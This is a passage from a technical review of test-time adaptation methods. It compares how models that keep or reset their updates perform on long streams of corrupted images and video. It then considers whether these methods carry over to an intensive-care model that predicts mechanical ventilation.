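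Sun and colleagues also tested a growing shift by raising the noise from the mildest level to the most severe over one pass through CIFAR-10. Every method made more errors as the noise increased, but errors rose more slowly with kept updates than for the source model. The resetting version also did worse than keeping updates. For two of the three noise types, keeping updates beat a model that had trained in advance on all the unlabelled test images. Sun and colleagues suggest that the advance training had to find features suited to both clean and noisy images, whereas the updating model could forget the clean ones.

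They also report that the online version failed in a network with batch normalisation, although the resetting version still worked. Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, rescales features by their mean and variance in the current batch. When a batch consists of altered copies of a single image, its mean and variance are poor estimates for images in general. The online version failed because this problem grew worse over thousands of steps. All the results above come from networks with group normalisation, which rescales each image on its own.

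### How much of a video to keep

In real video, neighbouring frames resemble each other, but distant ones may not. In *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a network on still images only, then had it mark the objects in each video frame. For the self-supervised task, they hid 80% of each frame and had the network fill in the hidden part. They used driving videos of up to 106 seconds and three videos of about five minutes each that people filmed while walking around. They restored the source weights at the start of each video, so updates accumulated for at most about 3,500 steps.

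| Version | Walking videos: average precision | Driving videos: overlap with true regions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 16.5 | 52.5 |
| Reset after every frame | 35.4 | 52.5 |
| Keep the weights | 36.1 | 54.4 |
| Keep the weights and train on the last 16 frames | 37.6 | 54.3 |
| Train on the whole video before predicting | 33.6 | 51.2 |

Higher is better in both columns. On the walking videos, test-time training with a reset after every frame gave roughly 90% of the total gain. On the driving videos, the whole gain depended on carrying weights over from one frame to the next. The benefit of keeping updates therefore varied a great deal between two sets of ordinary video, with the same method and settings.

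The last row is the most surprising. Here the network could train on every frame of the video, including future ones, and the researchers even used the labels to stop the training at the best moment. It still did worse than resetting after every frame. Sixteen frames cover 1.6 seconds, and on the driving videos used for tuning, both shorter and longer windows gave lower scores. (The best length was different for the walking videos, and the scores did not depend on it very strongly.)

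Wang, Sun and colleagues explain this with a bound on the excess error after training on the last $k$ frames:

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha}\left(k^2b^2d^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\right)$$

Here $d$ limits how much one frame differs from the next, and $b$ limits how fast the gradient of the main loss changes as the frame changes. $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random difference between the gradients of the main and self-supervised losses, and $\alpha$ is the minimum curvature of the main loss near its best weights. The first term grows with $k$ because old frames are out of date, while the second shrinks because averaging removes noise. The sum is smallest at $k=(\sigma^2/2b^2d^2)^{1/3}$, so if the scene changes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long.

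The bound assumes that the difference between the two gradients averages to zero. That rules out a steady pull from the self-supervised task, such as the one in the two-measurement example. The bound explains well why old frames become useless, but it cannot show whether a model would drift if it kept its updates for months.

In a further test that bears directly on hospitals, the researchers shuffled the frames of each driving video, and the version that kept its updates did worse than the source model. Shuffling does not affect a model that resets after every frame. Sun and colleagues had also shuffled their images, without this harm, but all the images in any one stream had the same corruption. An update that corrected for noise in one image therefore helped with the next, even if one showed a ship and the other a horse. In the videos, much of what the network learned from a frame apparently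 applied only to that scene.

### A stream of 7.5 million images

Until 2023, the usual long test for models that keep their updates joined the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C into a single stream of 750,000 images. The stream mixed easy and hard corruptions, so a drop in accuracy could come from either a damaged model or harder images. Press and colleagues also thought the stream was too short, so they built the benchmark Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), which has ten times as many images per run and nearly constant difficulty.

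Every image in CCC has two corruptions, for example motion blur and then snow. As the stream goes on, the first weakens and the second strengthens in steps of a quarter of a severity level. Once the first has gone, a third corruption begins to replace the second. To keep the difficulty constant, Press and colleagues first measured the accuracy of a standard network on 5,000 images for every pair of corruptions and every combination of severities, which took 463 million corrupted images. They then chose a path from each corruption to the next that kept this accuracy close to 34% for the easy level, 17% for medium and 2% for hard.

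At each point on the path, the software draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 photographs at random, depending on the speed, and crops and flips them. Each level has nine runs, one for each combination of three speeds and three orders of corruptions. At 64 images per update, a run has about 117,000 updates. The table shows the average percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, over whole runs.

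| Method | What carries over | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Nothing | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New batch statistics only | Nothing | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | All updates | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | Most updates, with 0.1% of weights restored per step | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | All updates | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | All updates, with a penalty for leaving the source weights | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
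| RDumb | Updates since the last reset, at most 1,000 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Two comparisons in this table come close to isolating the effect of accumulation. The method in the second row only recomputes the batch-normalisation mean and variance for each batch. Tent does the same but adds entropy updates, which it keeps. On the easy level, those updates turned a gain of 8.5 points over the source model into a loss of 30 points.

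The other comparison is between ETA and RDumb. ETA is a version of Tent that skips images with very uncertain predictions and images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. RDumb is ETA with a full reset every 1,000 updates. On the medium level, the resets raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%.

Resetting this infrequently loses little accuracy because ETA adapts fast. On corruptions set aside for tuning, its accuracy peaked after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had risen. In a separate comparison on the same corruptions, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000, and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Very frequent resets were worse than rare ones, which is consistent with the argument for keeping updates, even though never resetting was disastrous in the long run.

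Whether EATA's penalty can replace the reset seems to depend on the network. With a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, EATA reached 38.5% accuracy on the medium level, below both the source model (42.0%) and RDumb (50.2%). On the hard level it fell to 8.6%, against 22.0% for the source model. Doubling the penalty reduced EATA's accuracy on the medium level to 16.5%. The problem did not appear on the older stream of 750,000 images, where EATA was still more accurate than the source model (44.4% against 40.1%).

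RDumb can collapse too. With Swin, another transformer, it scored 8.0% on the hard level, below the source model's 9.3%, which meets Press and colleagues' own definition of collapse.

Lim and colleagues repeated the CCC tests in 2026 with newer methods. EATA collapsed on the hard level even with a ResNet-50, reaching 0.8% accuracy against 1.3% for the source model. Press and colleagues had measured 8.7%, but they had written their own version of EATA, so implementation details may explain the difference. Several newer methods also collapsed, but two that never fully reset the model, ROID and PeTTA, stayed above the source model on all three levels. ROID reached 49.9%, 40.5% and 12.5%, about as good as RDumb or better.

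The two surviving methods both counteract drift from the source weights. ROID mixes the source weights back into the current ones, and PeTTA adjusts a penalty according to how far the weights have moved. With a vision transformer, ROID averaged 14.3% on the hard level, slightly below the source model's 14.8%, and its results varied widely between runs. Lim and colleagues' results suggest that a model can go without full resets on some very long streams if another mechanism keeps pulling its weights back towards the source.

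### A short stream and single images

Guha Majumdar and Saha (August 2026) reported a more reassuring result in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. They ran Tent and EATA without resets through 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C. The stream went through six severe corruptions in blocks of 32 batches, then returned to the first two. When Gaussian noise came back after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy was 76.4%, up from 74.4% the first time. Its accuracy on motion blur was practically unchanged.

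That is good evidence against a rapid collapse, but the improvement is doubtful because the second passes probably reused images that Tent had already trained on. Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran a method that only recomputes batch statistics and therefore retains nothing. It scored exactly 72.46% on both passes through the noisy images and exactly 85.94% on both passes through the blurred ones, which would be very unlikely if the images had changed between passes.

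EATA's stability means even less here. Across the study's 75 combinations of corruption and severity, its accuracy differed from the statistics-only method's by an average of 0.09 points. Its filters evidently discarded so many images that it adapted too little to become unstable.

The stream's short length further limits the conclusion. Its 256 updates are about 0.2% of a CCC run, too few to trigger even one RDumb reset. On Press and colleagues' tuning data, ETA's accuracy had only just passed its peak after that many updates.

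*REALM*, by Seto, Theobald and colleagues, tested the smallest possible batch size, updating models after every image. On CIFAR-10 with heavy Gaussian noise, Tent soon gave every image the same label. *REALM* attributes this to large updates from a few early images with very uncertain predictions. On ImageNet-C, Tent averaged 21.5% accuracy and the source model 30.6%, but Tent's effect varied widely with the type of corruption. It reduced accuracy from 33.6% to 1.4% in fog and raised it from 28.4% to 49.2% on coarsely pixelated images.

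EATA avoids the damaging images by skipping them, though at a price. On noisy ImageNet photographs it used only about a fifth of them for updates. REALM instead uses uncertain images with less weight. It applies a function to the entropy $H$ that multiplies each image's gradient by a factor proportional to

$$\left(1+\frac{H}{\lambda(2-\alpha)}\right)^{\alpha/2-1}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ now set the scale and shape of the function, and the software adjusts both during adaptation. At the starting values for CIFAR-10, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.15$, a prediction spread evenly over all ten classes gets about 9% of the weight of a fully confident one.

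With this change, the model could accumulate updates from single images through the whole test set without collapsing. REALM averaged 37.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 36.5% for EATA. The accumulated updates also helped on new images with the same corruption. On 10,000 noisy photographs that Seto and colleagues had kept out of the stream, accuracy rose from 17.7% before adaptation to 18.1% after about 1,000 images and 25.2% after 20,000.

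### What decides the outcome

| Stream | Method | Updates without a reset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption (Sun and colleagues) | Rotation task, one image per update | 50,000 | Above the source model |
| ImageNet-C, one corruption (Seto and colleagues) | Tent, one image per update | 50,000 | Below the source model |
| CIFAR-10-C, six corruptions (Guha Majumdar and Saha) | Tent | 256 | No decline |
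| ImageNet-C, 15 corruptions (Press and colleagues) | ETA | About 11,700 | Above the source model |
| CCC, medium level (Press and colleagues) | ETA | About 117,000 | Collapse |

A method that does well on a short test can fail completely on a longer one. ETA scored 43.8% on the stream of 750,000 images, where the source model scored 18.0%, and Press and colleagues saw no sign that it was failing. On CCC, which is longer, ETA collapsed.

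Yet a long stream does not by itself cause collapse. Press and colleagues also ran Tent on the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions, repeated endlessly, and it had not collapsed after 100 million images. Lim and colleagues ran ETA through the same four ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times without resetting, and its accuracy rose from 30.6% on the first visit to 35.8% on the last. But on images of 109 classes in different visual styles, its accuracy fell from 41.2% to 34.2% over the 20 visits, though it remained slightly above the source model's.

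The difficulty of the images may explain part of this. The three levels of CCC have the same length and range of speeds, but ETA ended far above the source model on the easy level and far below it on the other two. When the source model is often wrong, entropy minimisation reinforces more wrong predictions.

Press and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with two classes and two input dimensions. Tent reached the same good solution with moderate and with stronger noise across the direction that separates the classes. It stayed there with moderate noise, but with stronger noise it moved on to a solution that was confident and inaccurate. An initial improvement is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform later.

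The loss also seems to matter. The first two rows of the table are the closest these studies come to a fair comparison, with the same photographs and corruptions, one image per update, and group normalisation in both networks. Training on rotations improved accuracy or left it almost unchanged for every corruption, while entropy minimisation ruined it for several. But the two experiments also differ in the size of the network, the weights they adapt and the step size. Press and colleagues tested no method with a self-supervised branch on CCC, so their results don't show whether test-time training would collapse there.

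The effect of batch size is harder to judge. Single images are risky for Tent, but REALM and the rotation task worked with them, and Tent still failed on CCC with batches of 64. Guha Majumdar and Saha found only small differences between batches of 32, 128 and 512, with Tent at 83.8%, 85.1% and 84.8%. Larger batches also meant fewer updates in their tests, so the results don't separate the two effects.

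The evidence on the speed of change is also indirect. Press and colleagues varied it fivefold but averaged their main results across speeds. The results on shuffled videos suggest that the important factor is whether one case is informative about the next. Keeping updates worked well when every image shared a corruption or when scenes changed smoothly, but it did harm when unrelated scenes followed one another.

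### From corrupted photographs to patients

Patients arrive in an intensive-care unit in roughly shuffled order, since one patient's illness does little to predict the next one's. Their data may still share a hospital-wide shift, such as high readings from a blood analyser, much as a set of images may share one corruption. Which comparison fits better has to be tested. The early sign from medicine is unfavourable, since Lu and Nemati saw performance gradually deteriorate as they kept updates over more patients, whereas Sun and colleagues had seen it keep improving on images.

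Artificial corruption also leaves the right answer unchanged, since a picture of a dog still shows a dog after fog is added. These experiments therefore test only changes in how the input looks, and don't cover cases where the same readings come to imply a different risk.

ImageNet's test set also differs from hospital data in having the same number of photographs for each class. At the hospital where 5.5% of stays led to ventilation, a batch of 64 patients would include three or four who needed it. A filter that skips predictions similar to earlier ones could discard most of the low-risk patients. Accuracy, the measure in nearly all of these studies, would stay high even if the model stopped predicting ventilation.

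Most image experiments also use far stronger shifts than a typical change of hospital, and adaptation has less to gain when corruption is mild. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of their 75 conditions, mostly slight changes in brightness or fog where the source model was already right at least 90% of the time. The largest loss they cite was 1.1 points, but those runs started afresh for each condition and lasted 50 batches. They do not show how such a loss would change if a hospital kept the updates for years.

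A hospital that updated its model once per stay would need a long time to match the 117,000 updates of a CCC run, since that would take more than half as many stays as the 216,536 in the sepsis study by Tranchellini and colleagues. A system that updated every hour would reach 117,000 much sooner, but many consecutive updates would use near-identical inputs from the same patient.

Finally, these experiments measure the accuracy of predictions, and few examine which features the model uses to make them. Accuracy stayed flat over 50,000 clean photographs, but as in the two-measurement example, a model could shift its reliance from one feature to another without any change in accuracy.

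## Image-stream experiments on when and how much to reset

RDumb's reset every 1,000 updates usually prevents collapse, but it also discards what the model has learned since the last reset. Lim and colleagues measured the effect on the hardest level of CCC by comparing accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.3 points, and the other 40% lowered it by an average of 11.6 points. The average reset therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points at first. Over the whole stream, resets still raised ETA's accuracy from 0.3% to 9.8%, because they kept it from collapsing later.

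After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to match its best batch from just before the reset. That is more than a fifth of the time until the next reset.

The accuracy lost to resetting is easiest to see on the repeated cycle of four ImageNet-C corruptions, where ETA did not collapse. Each visit has 20,000 images, so a reset every 1,000 batches falls in roughly every third visit. Accuracy was 36.8% on the third visit and 30.7% on the fourth, when the first reset happened. Without resets, it stayed close to 36%.

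There is also no reset interval that suits every stream. Hoang and colleagues tested three intervals on repeated cycles of 15 corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose with the interval, from 68.1% with a reset every 1,000 images to 74.0% with one after each corruption and 75.2% with one after each full cycle. On CIFAR-100-C, a similar collection with 100 classes, resetting after each corruption was worst, with 56.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for the shortest interval and 64.6% for the longest. Hoang and colleagues took RDumb's interval to be 1,000 images, but Press and colleagues had reset it every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. Most of Hoang and colleagues' comparisons with "RDumb" are therefore with a model that resets 64 times as often as the original.

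### Returning the weights gradually

Some methods avoid sudden losses by moving the weights a little way back towards the source model at every step:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;(1-\rho)\,\theta+\rho\,\theta_0$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the source weights, and $\rho$ is the fraction of the distance to them that each step removes. ROID mixes in the source weights this way. CoTTA fully restores a random 0.1% of the weights at each step, which on average has the same effect as $\rho=0.001$.

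EATA's penalty, $\lambda\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$, does something similar. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on this penalty removes a fraction $2\eta\lambda F_i$ of the distance between weight $i$ and its source value. The Fisher information $F_i$ is an average squared gradient. It is large for weights that strongly affect the source model's predictions, so EATA pulls those weights back more strongly. Estimating it requires sample inputs from the source distribution but no labels.

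With any such rule, old updates fade, but new ones keep arriving. If the new updates all push in one direction, the weights settle where that push balances the restoration. In the two-measurement example, restoration with $\rho=0.001$ would give almost no protection, moving the end point only from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.604, 0.796). To keep the two measurements about equally important, $\rho$ would have to be 0.05, as large as the step size in that example.

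This may be why CoTTA does poorly on CCC. A full reset removes all damage at once, whereas CoTTA restores only 0.1% of the weights at each step and keeps training with the rest. Each weight is restored every 1,000 steps on average, as often as in RDumb, yet CoTTA's accuracy on the medium level was 9.8% in the tests by Lim and colleagues, compared with 39.4% for ETA with RDumb's resets.

### Recurring streams and measured divergence

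A surveillance camera records the same cycle of daylight, dusk and darkness every day. Hoang and colleagues built *recurring streams* to test whether a model gets worse at conditions that recur. They ran each method through the same sequence of corruptions 20 times. They also placed images of the same class close together, so a few classes dominated each batch. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet-C.

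| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| EATA | 39.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| RoTTA | 31.7 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| TRIBE | 36.4 | 20.2 | 0.1 |
| ROID | 37.3 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
| PeTTA | 34.7 | 40.0 | 39.8 |

RoTTA and TRIBE are pseudo-label methods for streams with this kind of class order. Both seemed to work on the first visit, and TRIBE was still more accurate than the source model on the tenth. The class order probably contributed to EATA's collapse, since Lim and colleagues kept the classes in random order and saw EATA improve from 31.3% to 36.4% over 20 visits to their four corruptions. ROID was stable on ImageNet-C but reached only about 27% on CIFAR-10-C, where the source model reached 56.5%. It was already that inaccurate on the first visit, so the class order caused the problem there rather than accumulated updates.

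PeTTA, the method of Hoang and colleagues, uses the encoder's features to judge how far the model has moved. For each class $y$, it keeps a running average $\hat\mu_t^y$ of these features over the images that the model assigns to that class, and compares it with the average $\mu_0^y$ on source data:

$$\gamma_t^y=1-\exp\!\left(-(\hat\mu_t^y-\mu_0^y)^\top(\Sigma_0^y)^{-1}(\hat\mu_t^y-\mu_0^y)\right)$$

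The matrix $\Sigma_0^y$ holds the variance of each feature on source data, so a shift counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. The value of $\gamma_t^y$ is 0 if the averages are equal and approaches 1 as they separate. PeTTA averages $\gamma_t^y$ over the classes predicted in the current batch. It multiplies the penalty for leaving the source weights by this average $\bar\gamma_t$, and the update rate by $1-\bar\gamma_t$. A model far from its starting point therefore changes slowly, and the penalty pulls it back more strongly.

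PeTTA also has an *anchor loss*, which penalises predictions that differ from the source model's on the same image. On ImageNet-C, accuracy averaged 7.1% with a constant weight penalty and 31.9% with the anchor loss alone. Adding the adaptive penalty to the anchor loss raised accuracy to 38.0%, and then adding the adaptive update rate raised it to 39.5%. RoTTA reached only 32.4%, even with resets after every 75,000 images, which is close to the original RDumb interval.

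PeTTA's results on CCC are less consistent. Hoang and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 36%, Lim and colleagues reported 22.6% on the medium level, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reported only 13.4%. The source model's accuracy was about 17% in all three tests, so the images were probably of similar difficulty. The third result is below the source model's accuracy and would count as a collapse. PeTTA's performance may depend heavily on implementation details or settings.

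### Resetting on an alarm

SAR, the method of Niu, Wu and colleagues, resets the model only when entropy is very low, and by then the model may already have collapsed. When Lim and colleagues added this reset rule to ROID on one run of CCC's hardest level, accuracy fell from 11.8% without resets to 5.3%. They do not explain the drop.

For the alarm in their own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset, the software averages the network's raw class scores over each batch, converts the averages to probabilities $\hat p_c$, and computes

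$$C_t=\sum_c\hat p_c\log\hat p_c$$

This is the negative of the entropy. With 1,000 classes it runs from −6.9, when all classes are equally likely, to 0, when one class has all the probability. The software resets when $C_t$ exceeds its running average. After each reset, the average restarts from a high value to give the model time to adapt.

The reset covers a share of the layers, counted from the output end:

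$$r_t=0.5+20\,(C_t-\bar C_{t-1})$$

where $\bar C_{t-1}$ is the running average. At least half of the layers return to their source values, and all of them do if the excess reaches 0.025. (These are the settings for a ResNet-50, where the software adapts only the scale and shift settings of each normalisation layer.) Most of the benefit comes from sparing the early layers, and rather little from varying the share. On one run of the hardest level, always resetting half of the layers gave 20.8% accuracy and the variable share gave 21.4%, while resetting all of them gave 16.0%.

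A *recovery penalty* then restores some of what the reset removed. It has the same form as EATA's penalty but pulls the weights towards an average of earlier adapted weights instead of the source weights. Within each period between resets, every step counts equally towards this average, because the last weights before a reset are the most likely to be damaged. The penalty grows with the share of images on which the adapted model and the source model predict different classes.

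The table gives the accuracy of ROID with each reset policy, averaged over the nine runs at each level of CCC.

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |
| ROID with a reset every 1,000 batches | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 |

The adaptive version also did best on the repeated cycle of four corruptions, where its accuracy rose from 35.7% on the first visit to 43.0% on the last. ROID ended at 38.0% without resets and 35.8% with fixed resets. Partial resets evidently let the model build on what it learned in earlier visits, which full resets prevent.

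Still, the alarm is rather sensitive to small design details. Averaging the probabilities instead of the raw scores reduced accuracy on the hardest level to 0.7%. A different formula for the speed of the running average gave 51.5% on the easy level but 0.3% on the hard one. Lim and colleagues chose their settings using part of a run from the hardest level, which gives the method a slight advantage there. The method also did well in their other tests, which used the same settings.

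The alarm probably also triggers some resets when the model is healthy, because a score often exceeds its own running average through ordinary variation. When Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold to cause more false alarms, accuracy improved. Their explanation is that a batch with one-sided predictions produces a harmful update whether or not the model is collapsing. Frequent partial resets may therefore be useful even in a healthy model.

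The recovery penalty could bring slow drift back after a reset. If many small updates have gradually made blood urea more important than respiratory rate, the average of earlier weights includes that change, and the penalty would restore it. In an experiment on the four-corruption cycle, Lim and colleagues delayed each reset until the score exceeded its average by 0.01. ETA's accuracy averaged 28.3%, compared with 36.9% for resets without the delay and 35.9% for no resets. They attribute the loss to damaged weights that entered the average.

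### Does the timing matter?

Corruptions change at a constant speed in the standard CCC runs, so Lim and colleagues built a variant in which each corruption's duration is picked at random from three options. On one run of the hardest level, ROID reached 16.5% accuracy without resets, 16.0% with fixed resets and 21.6% with adaptive ones. They conclude that a fixed schedule can hinder adaptation when shifts are unpredictable.

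This is weak evidence. On the corresponding standard run, the three figures were 9.6%, 14.0% and 21.2%, so the version with fixed resets became more accurate when the durations were random. It lost its advantage because ROID without resets improved even more. A half-point difference on a single run also means little, because ROID's accuracy varied from 8.7% to 17.1% across the nine standard runs.

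Lim and colleagues also replaced the alarm in their method with fixed intervals, keeping the partial resets and the recovery penalty. Each figure is the accuracy on one run.

| Interval in batches | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.96 | 5.91 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 49.88 | 39.69 | 15.75 |
| 20,000 | 49.83 | 40.58 | 17.16 |
| 50,000 | 49.90 | 40.16 | 14.26 |
| Adaptive | 51.19 | 42.42 | 21.36 |

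The failure at an interval of 1,000 is puzzling because RDumb uses the same interval successfully. Adding RDumb's full resets to ROID gave 49.6%, 39.8% and 14.1% on the same runs. So the interval alone cannot be the cause, and the failure must come from combining it with partial resets or the recovery penalty. Damage building up in the layers that are not reset is an obvious possible cause, but it should be at least as bad with longer intervals. Lim and colleagues offer no explanation, and the result is little evidence for or against RDumb itself.

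RDumb++, from Mishra, keeps RDumb's full reset but changes its timing. It tracks the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the entropy $H$ and resets when

$$\frac{|H-\mu_t|}{\sigma_t}>2.5$$

A second version applies the same rule to the KL divergence between the current prediction and a reference prediction. Because the rule also responds to unusually high entropy, it can detect a change in the images before they damage the model. Mishra tested both versions on the medium level of CCC, with one million images per run.

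RDumb averaged 41.6%, the entropy alarm 44.2% and the KL alarm 43.8%. The alarms' gains over RDumb, 2.1 to 2.6 points, are smaller than the 3 to 5 points Mishra claims in the conclusion. The entropy alarm gained 5.7 points when corruptions changed fastest and 0.5 when they changed slowest, so good timing seems to matter most on fast-changing streams.

Mishra also tried *soft resets*, which move all weights halfway back to the source model. They brought almost no improvement over RDumb, at 41.7% with either alarm. This is consistent with the success of partial resets in the tests by Lim and colleagues, because partial resets completely remove the damage in the layers where it is probably worst, while soft resets only halve it everywhere.

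### Keeping the source of the labels fixed

CoTTA and several other methods use two copies of the network. The *teacher* produces pseudo-labels and the *student* trains on them. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{teacher}}\;\leftarrow\;\beta\,\theta_{\mathrm{teacher}}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_{\mathrm{student}}$$

The usual value is $\beta=0.999$. Averaging smooths out random errors. After $n$ steps, the source weights' direct share in the teacher is $\beta^n$, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and below 0.01% after 10,000. By then, the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes, so averaging may not prevent collapse, although many researchers assumed that it did. Setting $\beta$ to 0.9999 makes the source weights' share decline ten times more slowly.

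*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (September 2026) reports that an averaged teacher only postpones collapse. With CoTTA's training loss alone, the student's mean accuracy was 27.3% over one pass through ImageNet-C but 7.9% over 20 passes. With the teacher fixed at the source weights ($\beta=1$), the figures were 28.8% and 31.3%.

The researchers compared the two kinds of teacher in four complete methods, on five long streams and with two batch sizes. Accuracy ended at least one point below the source model's in 21 of the 40 cases with averaged teachers and in three with fixed teachers, all three with batches of ten images. The researchers also counted *negative flips*, images that the source model gets right and the adapted model gets wrong. The rate of negative flips rose over time in most tests with averaged teachers and stayed steady in those with fixed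 teachers. A hospital could calculate the same rate once it knew its patients' outcomes.

A fixed teacher can also limit the student's accuracy. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C with batches of 64, replacing CoTTA's averaged teacher with a fixed one reduced accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. That is still well above the source model's 18.0%, but it is a large loss on a stream where the averaged teacher had not yet failed. With a slower average ($\beta=0.9999$), CoTTA was also more accurate than the fixed-teacher version after 20 passes, but fell well below it when the researchers extended the test to 100.

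In *Not Every Correction Helps*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) freeze the whole network. Their method, GAIN, stores only summary statistics about earlier images, such as the average features of each class. It makes a second prediction from the distance between a new image's features and these averages, then combines the two predictions, giving the second more weight if the statistics support it well.

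On ImageNet-C, GAIN raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 44.2% to 61.9%. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 5.4 points for the source model to 6.0. Over ten repeated cycles, accuracy stayed between 61.9% and 62.6%. GAIN still carries information from case to case, so their order can affect its predictions. But the network's weights cannot drift, and a reset only has to clear the statistics.

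### One patient and a yes-or-no outcome

Most of these alarms rely on batches. With a single patient, the score $C_t$ only measures how confident the model is about that patient. It would be equally high whether the model correctly rated a healthy patient as low-risk or had collapsed and rated a sick patient the same way.

Lim and colleagues found that small batches also reduced accuracy. On the easy level of CCC, their method reached 25.6% with four images per batch and 6.5% with two, both below the source model's 33.9%. With single images, all methods of this kind performed close to random guessing. Batch normalisation probably explains part of this. Lim and colleagues suggest collecting cases until there are enough for an update, but then a patient's own data could no longer improve that patient's prediction.

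Rare outcomes would cause problems even with larger batches. At the hospital where 5.5% of stays led to ventilation, about 3% of random batches of 64 patients and 40% of batches of 16 would contain no ventilated patient. Predictions for such a batch should be skewed toward no ventilation. With the ResNet-50 settings, a fall in the batch's average predicted risk from 5.5% to 4.6% would be enough to reset every layer.

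Lim and colleagues tested uneven batches by letting images of the same class arrive close together. Accuracy with ROID was 49.1%, compared with 49.5% in random order. But all 1,000 classes were equally common over the whole stream, unlike in a setting where one outcome is always rare. Mishra acknowledges that the RDumb++ alarms may be unreliable when some classes are much more common than others.

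The recovery penalty would be very weak in this setting. Its strength is proportional to the square of the rate at which the adapted and source models predict different classes, and both would predict "no ventilation" for nearly every patient. If their predictions differed for 2% of patients, the penalty would have 0.04% of its maximum strength.

GAIN works better on single cases, reaching 60.2% accuracy with one image at a time, though its calibration error rose to 11.4 points. But Zhang and colleagues designed it to favour classes that it has predicted less often, which makes sense when all classes are equally common. If the outcome occurs in 5.5% of cases and predictions for both classes are equally reliable, the second prediction would start from odds of about 17 to 1 in favour of ventilation. A hospital would have to replace that part of the method.

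Gradual restoration and fixed teachers need no alarm, so a rare outcome would not trigger them at the wrong time. PeTTA's distance measure can also work with two classes and a running average over individual patients. However, it would respond to changes in the patients as well as in the encoder, and it could miss a change in feature importance. In the two-measurement example, the encoder's output has nearly the same distribution before and after blood urea overtakes respiratory rate in importance, so the class averages would barely move.

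A more direct check is to score each patient with both the adapted model and the source model. In that example, the two scores would eventually differ, typically by 0.28 standard deviations. A hospital could detect this difference by comparing the two scores across many patients, without waiting for outcomes, but it would need outcomes to find out which model was right.

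## The intensive-care study that compared resetting with carrying over

Lu and Nemati tested both resetting the weights and carrying updates over on intensive-care records. Every hour, their model estimates whether a patient will need invasive mechanical ventilation, in which a machine takes over breathing through a tube in the windpipe, within the next 24 hours. They presented the method, Adaptive Test-Time Training (AdaTTT), at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference.

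### Patients and inputs

The researchers developed the model on 24,943 adult stays from 2016 to 2023 at a hospital they call Site A. In 1,308 of those stays (5.2%), the patient went on a ventilator. They then tested the model on three other groups.

| Test group | Period | Stays | Ventilated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | January to June 2024 | 1,835 | 104 (5.7%) |
| Site B | January 2023 to August 2024 | 2,564 | 141 (5.5%) |
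| MIMIC-IV | Sample of a public database | 2,069 | 244 (11.8%) |

The first group comes from the same hospital as the development data but from a later period, so it should show the least distribution shift. The MIMIC-IV group is a random sample that Lu and Nemati drew from 35,534 stays to save computing time. In the full set, 15.4% of stays led to ventilation, so a random sample of this size should contain about 319 ventilated patients, give or take 16. It contains 244, which is too low to be due to chance, and Lu and Nemati don't explain the difference.

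AdaTTT builds on Vent.io, a model that Lam, Lu and colleagues ran on live hospital data in *Development, deployment, and continuous monitoring of a machine learning model* (2024). Both models make their first prediction four hours after admission and a new one every hour until the patient goes on a ventilator or leaves the unit. The input is 292 numbers. Fifty are vital signs and laboratory values, and 92 describe the patient's age and background, chronic illnesses, medications, and signs of inflammation or organ failure. The other 150 are the average over the past 72 hours, the latest change, and the time since the last measurement for each of the first fifty.

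When an hour has no new reading, the software repeats the old one for up to 24 hours and then substitutes an average. Some targets are therefore averages, which weakens one advantage test-time training has over pseudo-labels, that of using real measurements as targets. Hospitals also differ in how often they order each test, so an encoder could partly adapt to local testing habits.

### Weighted masking and four prototypes

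The self-supervised branch of AdaTTT rebuilds a patient's record from a corrupted copy. The software replaces each hidden value with a randomly drawn value of the same measurement from other patients. One loss is the average squared error over all inputs, and a second covers only the hidden ones.

Plain test-time training hides every input with the same probability. Lu and Nemati wanted a task more closely tied to the outcome, as their error bounds recommend, so they made the probability of hiding input $j$ depend on its importance $I_j$:

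$$p_j=\frac{I_j-a}{b-a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest importance of any input.

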